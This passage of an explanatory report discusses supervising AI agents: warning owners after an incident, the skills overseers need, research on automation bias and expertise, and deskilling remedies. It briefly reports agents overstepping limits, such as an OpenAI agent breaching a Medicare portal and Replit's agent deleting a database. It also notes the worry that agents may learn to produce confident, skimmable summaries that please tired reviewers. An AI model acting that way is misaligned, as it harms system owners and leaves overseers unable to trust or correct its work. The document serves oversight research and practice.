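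OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell Services Australia. The damage looked small. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese saying much the same about personal information. But the weakness in the portal was open to anyone else who found it, and only Services Australia could close it. The owner of a damaged system needs a warning as soon as there is a credible sign of a breach, even if the sender doesn't yet know the cause.

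A warning should also go to someone who will see it quickly. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so it went unread for almost 36 hours. Phoning the agency's security chief before sending the email would have taken a few minutes. The sender should ask for confirmation and try someone else if none comes. Services Australia then took until about 19 September to inform the national bodies, so the receiving organisation needs its own list of people to call.

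A first warning can be short: what the agent did and when, which systems it touched, what the sender has stopped, what the sender doesn't know yet, and a contact's name and phone number. Similarly, the GDPR normally gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and lets it supply missing details later.

A wrong refusal isn't a data breach, so that deadline wouldn't apply to Pell's council. The council should still tell the agent's developer on the day it confirms the fault, because other councils may be using the same rulebook search. The developer can warn them and may be able to tell from its own records whether they have refused tenants for the same reason. The council should also tell Pell that day, without waiting to find out why the search failed, because she may be about to borrow money for a month's rent that the council owes her.

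## The skills a supervisor of agents needs

Correcting Ruth Pell's claim takes several skills. The people handling it have to know that the rules exclude arrears, trace the mistake to the rulebook search, and stop the other refusals in the meantime. The EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence but leaves them to work out what that is. The simplest way is to go through each supervisory task and ask what a competent person can do that a novice can't.

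### What a competent supervisor can do

Some of the skills are technical, although none of them requires knowing how to build a language model.

| Skill | A novice | A competent supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a trace | Reads the agent's commentary from the top | Goes to the step that produced the key figure and looks for a logged search or query behind it |
| Knowing the agent's tools and permissions | Knows what the agent is for | Can list what it can read, change and send, and what it can't see |
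| Designing a test | Reruns an example that already worked | Picks a case that a likely mistake would get wrong, and works out the answer first |
| Basic statistics | Takes 20 correct cases in a row as proof | Knows that the error rate could still be about 14% |
| Isolating a fault | Rewrites the instructions and tries again | Changes one thing at a time and reruns each version several times |
| Restoring a prior state | Asks the agent whether it can undo the damage | Knows where the backup is and has practised restoring it |

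A good test starts with a guess about how the agent might fail. To test an agent that calculates sick pay, a supervisor might invent an employee who went from full-time to part-time halfway through the month. In the silent-error experiment, the most common reason for missing an error was running checks unrelated to it.

A supervisor who knows the field can tell which guesses are worth making. A novice checks that a refusal letter is clear and its sums add up, while a benefits specialist notices that pay jumped by a third in one month and wonders whether it includes arrears. Knowing the field also helps her state a task and its limits. Pell's caseworker asked the agent only to assess the claim and prepare the outcome. A specialist could have told it to list every line on each payslip, and to stop and ask if one month looked unusual.

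Proportionate doubt means checking hardest where mistakes are likely or harmful. A novice who has just read about AI errors may query everything and overrule many correct recommendations. A supervisor also needs to notice signs of her own fatigue, such as not remembering the last claim, and hand over the queue when they appear. She can't simply resist fatigue. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies in which people couldn't sustain efficient attention for hours.

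Explaining a decision means telling the person affected which facts and which rule led to it, and what evidence would change it. Someone who can only repeat the agent's summary can't do that. Refusing under pressure means not approving claims there isn't time to check, even when a manager wants the queue cleared by five o'clock. A novice may not know she is allowed to refuse, while an experienced supervisor knows she is, records her reason and tells someone senior that the queue needs more people.

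### Twenty professionals and a missing column

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched people with different levels of skill use the same agent on the same task. The 20 participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes and an agent that writes and runs code, and thought aloud while working. The task, taken from a real hiring assessment, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. But the data didn't record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions.

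Participants therefore had to invent a proxy for leaving. When left to itself, the agent built one from the same columns it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver, then use low attendance to predict who leaves. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate and give the company no useful information. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw, which none of those 11 participants noticed. Only two participants in the study recognised the problem, and both were data scientists.

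The more work participants left to the agent, the more of the task they completed (a correlation of 0.59) and the less they understood the result (0.73). Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't explain how their models worked. One data scientist, who understood everything, completed only an eighth of the task.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The time limit probably also made it harder to both finish the work and understand it, since the original job applicants had several days.

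Experts, meaning people who rated their own data-science skills highly, more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data and questioned the agent's method. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief and skimmed the agent's response. On average, experts scored 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One expert passed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reading the output.

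Novices also tended to overestimate their own involvement. Seven of the 12 had said they kept more control over an agent than they did in the session, and none had said they kept less. They were describing their usual work, which may differ from the session, but employers who ask applicants how carefully they supervise AI should expect them to overstate it.

Two participants asked the agent to check its own work, but both completed the task without catching the flaw in their models. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% of participants could tell from reading an analysis of a software tool that it had wrongly left out the people who didn't use it. But nobody caught an error that required comparing the text with the results. The text explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlations in the results were practically zero.

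### How far knowledge of the field matters

The clearest figures on field knowledge come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

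| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half the cases wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did barely better than the least experienced. All three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might miss the effect of experience. The AI was simulated and made many more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact percentages won't apply to real work.

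Experience may help partly because it makes checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong output more often. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that doctors tend to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople tend to adopt the explanation. Even doctors deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view.

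It is sensible to require supervisors to know the field, but that knowledge is a poor reason to stop measuring which errors they catch. They also need to know the particular field they are supervising. Four of the five software engineers in the study by Ma and colleagues were novices at the task they were given. Programming skill made a detectable difference to finding silent errors in code, but experience with AI agents did not.

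Working well with AI may be a skill of its own. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. The people who did best alone often, but not always, did best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with the AI was unrelated to how well they did alone. People whose messages showed they were thinking about what the model knew got better results with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

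This is a reason to hire good communicators only if they will be able to question the agent. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people worked alone or received AI advice they couldn't discuss. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A caseworker who can only approve or reject a finished letter is in much the same position, however good she is at asking questions.

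### What frameworks and consultants ask for

Official frameworks mostly describe what any worker should know. The US Department of Labor published its AI Literacy Framework on 13 February 2026 (Maurer, 2026, *DOL Releases AI Literacy Framework for the U.S. Workforce*). Under the framework, workers should understand the principles of AI, explore its uses, direct it effectively, evaluate its output and use it responsibly. This includes stating a task clearly, checking facts against trusted sources and taking more care when the stakes are higher. The framework doesn't cover traces, permissions or recovery. The department presents it as a baseline and leaves managing AI systems to more advanced roles.

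A person can meet that baseline without having supervised an agent. The 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had all used ChatGPT, but the paper describes them as new to the decisions about trust and control that arise when software can send emails and run commands.

Research frameworks go further, but the skills have proved difficult to measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a framework that divides "AI fluency" into delegation, description, discernment and diligence. They also cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do, while the rest relied on people's ratings of themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) sorts the skills into knowledge and use, critical checking, appropriate reliance, and operating agents, and found no instrument that covers all four.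 It recommends judging people who use agents by their permission choices, test results and recovery decisions as well as their final answers.

An employer that designs its own test has to make sure that it measures the applicant. If applicants may use an AI, some will simply copy its answer, and Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut a question's "AI floor". With a floor of *c*, a test needs about

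(1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)

times as many questions to be equally precise about a person whose ability matches their difficulty. If copying works half the time, that means three times as many. An insurer could run its agent on each test case before using it. If copying the agent's answer fails in 29 runs out of 29, the floor for that method is probably below 10%. Peh and colleagues also suggest switching the AI off afterwards and asking people to explain the work they have just submitted.

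Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* claims that managers increasingly act as "auditors, troubleshooters and escalation points" and calls the discipline AgentOps. These tasks are real, but Gartner, which sells management advice, gives no evidence that training in AgentOps helps managers catch more errors. It also suggests that agents pass cases to a person when their confidence is low, but that would not catch the errors an agent makes with high confidence.

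Experimental support for these skills varies widely and is strongest for field knowledge. There is also some support for knowing what information an agent uses. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered simulated ships away from collisions with help from an imperfect aid. Those who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence brought no benefit.

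The evidence that supervisors need to be able to isolate faults and restore data comes mainly from incidents such as Replit's agent deleting a database. The Cigna and Minab cases suggest that the ability to refuse under pressure is essential, but it is hard to test in a laboratory, where nobody's job is at risk. Plenty of evidence shows that supervisors get tired, but very little shows that they can learn to notice it in time, so fixed breaks are probably more reliable than self-awareness.

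### What workers want, and which skills may gain value

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers how much human involvement their tasks need. Their scale runs from H1, where the agent does everything alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of 104 occupations, workers most often wanted the middle level, H3, which is an equal partnership. For nearly half of the 844 tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than a panel of AI experts thought necessary.

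Shao and colleagues ranked skills once by the average wage of the work that uses them and once by how much human involvement experts thought that work needs. Analysing information ranked much lower on involvement than on pay, while interpersonal and organisational skills ranked higher. The researchers see this as an early sign that interpersonal skills will gain value as agents spread.

That may be right about doing the work, but the experts rated how much a person must contribute to complete a task, which is weak evidence of what someone needs to know to check it. The two people who recognised the circular model in Ma and colleagues' study did so because they could analyse data. An employer that stopped hiring analysts because agents do the analysis would soon have nobody able to check the agents' work.

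The ratings also date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The experts would probably now say that many of the tasks need less human involvement, but it is harder to guess whether workers would want less.

### Dividing the skills in a hospital

Few people have all these skills, and an organisation doesn't need any one person to have them all. In a hypothetical hospital, an agent reads 240 referral letters a day from family doctors and proposes an urgent or routine appointment for each patient. It books the 60 urgent appointments itself, because a mistake would only waste an appointment, and a nurse audits a sample. The nurse or a colleague must approve the 180 routine ones, because a patient with cancer who is wrongly classed as routine could wait months.

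Approving the 180 daily letters takes nine hours at three minutes each. If a nurse can check carefully for five hours a day, the hospital needs two nurses. It divides the rest of the supervision as follows.

| Role | Who | Main skills | What they can decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field expert | Two specialist nurses, with a consultant for doubtful cases | Knowledge of the field, proportionate doubt, explaining decisions to patients | Whether a patient can wait |
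| Technical operator | An analyst who spends half the day on the agent | Traces, permissions, isolating faults, restoring bookings | Whether to cut off the agent's access in an emergency |
| Accountable manager | The head of outpatient services | Setting the agent's task and limits, reading error rates, refusing under pressure | Whether the agent goes back to work |

A nurse opens a referral for a 67-year-old man with tiredness and indigestion. The agent has proposed a routine appointment. She opens the attached blood test and sees that he is short of iron, which in a man of his age can be a sign of bowel cancer. She changes the appointment to urgent and tells the operator that the agent's summary didn't mention the blood test.

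The operator finds in the trace that the agent never read the attachment. On Tuesday, some doctors' surgeries began sending test results as scanned images, which the agent's document tool can't open. The logs show 45 other routine referrals with scanned results. The manager stops the agent's bookings and pays a nurse overtime to reread the 45 letters, which takes just over two hours. She also accepts that the hospital's waiting times will look worse this month.

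Without the operator, the nurse would have helped one patient and left the other 45 in the queue. The operator could have found the unread attachments but wouldn't have known that low iron mattered, and neither of them could have ordered the overtime.

Dividing the skills also creates gaps. The nurses may assume that the operator would notice an attachment the agent hadn't read, while the operator may assume that the nurses open every attachment. Some people who approved targets with Maven reportedly made a similar mistake about what the software checked. The hospital should write down who checks what, and tell the nurses which documents the agent can't read. Designing tests works best when a nurse suggests a dangerous case and the operator builds it.

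Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent not be someone who benefits when its output is accepted. The head of outpatient services answers for waiting times and so has a reason to keep the agent running, so the hospital could also let its patient safety lead suspend the agent.

The arrangement still saves time. Before the hospital used the agent, nurses spent five minutes on each of the 240 letters, or 20 hours a day. Nurses now spend nine hours a day and the operator spends four, so the hospital saves about seven hours, minus the time spent on audits. If approving each routine letter took six minutes, the approvals alone would take 18 hours and the saving would disappear.

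### What is known about training

Most trials of training in this area involve doctors and chatbots, so they are only an approximate guide to supervising agents. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

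The doctors who received flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of good general training, but it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every doctor had taken the course.

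A lecture followed by practice had a similar limit. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who learned about the limitations of AI and then used it on a case. The AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students did, but they didn't reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence.

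Doctors trained to use AI did better when the screen also showed ratings of the AI's reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, three of which had errors in the AI's suggestions. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light that rated each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models supplied the ratings, so the light could still be green when all three made the same mistake.

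The silent-error experiment is still the most encouraging result for training itself. People fixed far more errors after seeing how they had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The ship experiment suggests that a short briefing on what information an agent uses is also worth including.

Simulation would give supervisors both practice and feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors with deliberately wrong AI advice and having them assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice. Mitchell and colleagues propose teaching supervisors which errors to expect and how to recognise when their attention is slipping. These proposals are sensible but still need testing.

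A single session is unlikely to be enough. Ma and colleagues cite research in which learners had to practise a new piece of knowledge about seven times before they mastered it. One designer in their own study spent the session asking the agent good questions about statistics but couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

The hospital could test its own course by training a randomly chosen half of its nurses first, planting the same errors in everyone's queue, and counting false alarms as well as catches. Suppose untrained nurses catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overrule 3% of correct recommendations, while trained nurses catch 60% and overrule 10%. The course would have made the nurses more suspicious, but no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, because *d′*, the measure that combines both figures, is about 1.6 for the untrained nurses and 1.5 for the trained ones.

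## How supervisors lose their skills and how to keep them

A caseworker who knows to check a payslip for arrears probably learned this by calculating hundreds of incomes herself. Once an agent does the calculations, she gets less practice, and her new colleagues may get none. Losing the ability to do a task after a machine takes it over is called deskilling. As a result, a council could hire skilled supervisors and find a few years later that they miss errors they would once have caught.

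### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated factories and aircraft. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine, and leave people the rest.
2. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who only watches a machine gradually becomes inexperienced again.
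3. The operator still has to take over when the machine can't cope.
4. By then something has usually gone wrong, so taking over needs more skill than the routine work did.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Whether a machine takes over the routine work depends on the workplace. Ruth Pell's council leaves all the reading and arithmetic to its agent, whereas a doctor whose software highlights suspicious spots on a screen still does the whole examination. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people have to take over from a machine. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after a sensor gave faulty airspeed readings, and the plane stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation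 Systems*, the accident report listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. One crash can't show how common such failures are.

Agents may be harder to supervise than the machines Bainbridge had in mind. A factory operator usually hears an alarm, but Pell's caseworker got no signal that she needed to step in. Bainbridge did notice that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but agents often fail without any obvious sign.

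### Which skills fade

Skills fade without use, some much faster than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures, doing calculations and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

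Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation also lose their skills. They put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different systems. Only two of the pilots ever practised without the autopilot and related aids, yet most could still control the plane well. When they flew an arrival by hand without these aids, they missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments, by about 730 feet on average. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments.

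Each pilot took the test only once, so Casner and colleagues couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. But the pattern matches the 1971 result, and it is worrying for people who supervise agents, because their work is almost entirely mental. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks, so people who stay engaged while they supervise may keep more of their skill.

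### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. It compares examinations that 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, did without the software before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

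The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the time spent could significantly affect detection.

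Some of the study's other results fit poorly with a real loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before it was introduced. Since trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, either the doctors had become worse even with its help or the patients were different.

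Newer studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The results don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

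Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors at one centre had AI in half of their examination rooms for three years, and their detection rate without it did not fall, though they might have improved anyway in that time, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It is plausible that AI makes experienced doctors worse at working alone, but the evidence so far is limited.

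### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summed it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare views or doubt an answer, so they gradually get worse at doing these things. The agents could get worse too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

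Much of the evidence they cite is about people who use AI for their own work, not people who have supervised agents for months. For example, one study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this doesn't show that those people had lost any ability to check an agent's work. Their claim is a reasonable prediction from Bainbridge's argument and the pilot studies, but it still needs a direct test.

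Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users only have to judge a search engine's results, whereas they are expected to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The comparison with search engines seems weak, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies suggest that the effects may be modest, at least where people still do most of the work themselves. There is little evidence on whether people adapt.

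Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. But they point out that people need the same fading skills to judge an explanation, and that no screen can make up for an exhausting shift. In the experiments described earlier, better screens helped in some tests but not in others, which supports their view. Even if a screen showed the £330 next to Pell's total, a caseworker would still need to know why it matters.

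A third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's intentions that they no longer need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway. Even an agent that fully shared the council's aims could have missed the rule on arrears, because alignment doesn't supply missing facts. The objection is stronger if it is about accuracy. Once reviewers' overrides introduce more errors than they fix, the council might do better to have a few experts keep up their skills than to have everyone review claims. It would still need those experts to audit the agent.

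### Juniors who never learn the work

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", a term it credits to Berzin and Topol for what happens when AI does the mental work a beginner would have learned from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, argues that deskilling is easier to see and treat than never-skilling. A hospital can compare a doctor's results with her past ones and give her back the practice she lost, but a trainee who never had the skill has no earlier results for comparison.

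Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and whose successors wouldn't have that experience. A team can lose skill even if nobody in it gets worse. Suppose caseworkers who learned the job before the agent arrived catch 40% of its errors, and those who learned it afterwards catch 20%. If a team starts with ten experienced caseworkers and replaces one of them with a beginner each year, its catch rate will fall from 40% to 30% in five years.

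The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger than the evidence that it erodes established skills. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help weren't significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the help passively. They would need these skills to supervise a coding agent. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, has warned that juniors who rely on AI may not develop the "skills necessary to validate AI-written code". *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with GPT-4, without safeguards designed for teaching, scored 17% lower on later exams they took without it.

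How beginners use AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was removed, but their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. AI can also teach well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class.

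The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill either, but they still had to guide the camera and examine the bowel themselves. A junior caseworker has little to do except approve the claim when an agent prepares all of it.

### Five remedies and what they cost

Suppose a council has ten caseworkers who each work 35 hours a week. Approving a recommendation takes four minutes, and settling a claim from scratch takes 30. The table estimates how much staff time five remedies would take at this council.

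| Remedy | What the council does | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Each caseworker redoes four settled claims a week without seeing the agent's answer | 20 |
| Reserved cases | Caseworkers settle 40 live claims a week without the agent | 17 |
| Rotation | Each caseworker switches between approvals and other work twice a day, losing ten minutes each time | 17 |
| Simulated failures | Everyone takes part in a three-hour drill each quarter, which takes 20 hours to prepare | 4 |
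| Protected training posts | Two trainees spend half their week on claims from scratch, and a senior colleague gives them five hours of feedback | 40 |

All five would take 98 hours a week, more than a quarter of the team's time. But the agent saves 26 minutes on each claim, so the council would recover those hours after about 230 claims, which ten people could approve in under two hours. Managers may still object. In the hospital fieldwork behind *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff described losing skill in planning and checking by hand, and an administrator responded, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

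Aviation regulators support **regular unaided work**. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that Europe's regulator recommended it in 2013, and that in 2017 the US regulator advised airlines to encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot when it is safe. However, the rules don't require manual practice more often than the annual check. The pilot studies support frequent practice for mental skills, and Bainbridge adds that people need feedback to learn from it. The council already has to recheck some claims to measure the agent's error rate, and caseworkers can get much of their practice from these at no extra cost. A random sample of 300 would give each caseworker 30 claims.

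**Reserved cases**, which caseworkers decide without the agent, add slightly less work than practice on old claims, because somebody has to settle the live ones anyway. They also ensure the council can still settle claims if the agent breaks down. The council should pick them at random, since caseworkers who saw only difficult claims might forget what a normal one looks like. Reserving cases could be unfair to tenants if the agent is more accurate than the caseworkers, so the council could run the agent on each case afterwards and investigate any disagreement before sending the decision letter.

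The colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether doing some work without AI preserves skill. The Polish and Japanese centres both did about half of their examinations without AI, and unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, doing nearly half of their work unaided didn't prevent it.

**Rotation** mainly reduces fatigue. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, which supports short turns at live monitoring. But rotation preserves a skill only if the other job uses it. A caseworker who moves from approving claims to answering phones gets a rest but no practice at calculating claimants' incomes.

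**Simulated failures** let people rehearse events too rare to learn from on the job, such as restoring a deleted database. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 15 novices to practise keyhole surgery on a simulator or to have no training. Five months later, the trained group had got slightly worse on the simulator but had kept their improvement when operating on live pigs. This is encouraging, but the study was small and tested only beginners, so it doesn't show that drills preserve experts' skills.

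Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so drills should teach general ways to diagnose problems. She also warns against making a real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it. A council that plants errors in its caseworkers' queue should therefore do so rarely.

**Protected training posts** are the most expensive of these remedies, but also the only one designed for people who haven't yet learned the job. Experiments show that beginners can learn less when AI does their thinking, but they don't show that protected posts produce better supervisors. A cheaper version would let trainees use the agent only after they had attempted the claim, or have it give hints instead of answers, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests. A council may also be reluctant to pay for training when a neighbouring one can hire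 the caseworker as soon as she is good at the job. Councils could reduce that risk by sharing the cost.

To find out whether any of this works, the council needs to test how well its caseworkers do without the agent, once before it arrives and then every year. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly proposes periodic tests of how well surgeons work without AI. The first test is easy to skip because nobody has lost any skill yet, but the council can't do it later. Budzyń and colleagues could look for a decline only because the Polish centres had records of what their doctors found before the AI arrived.
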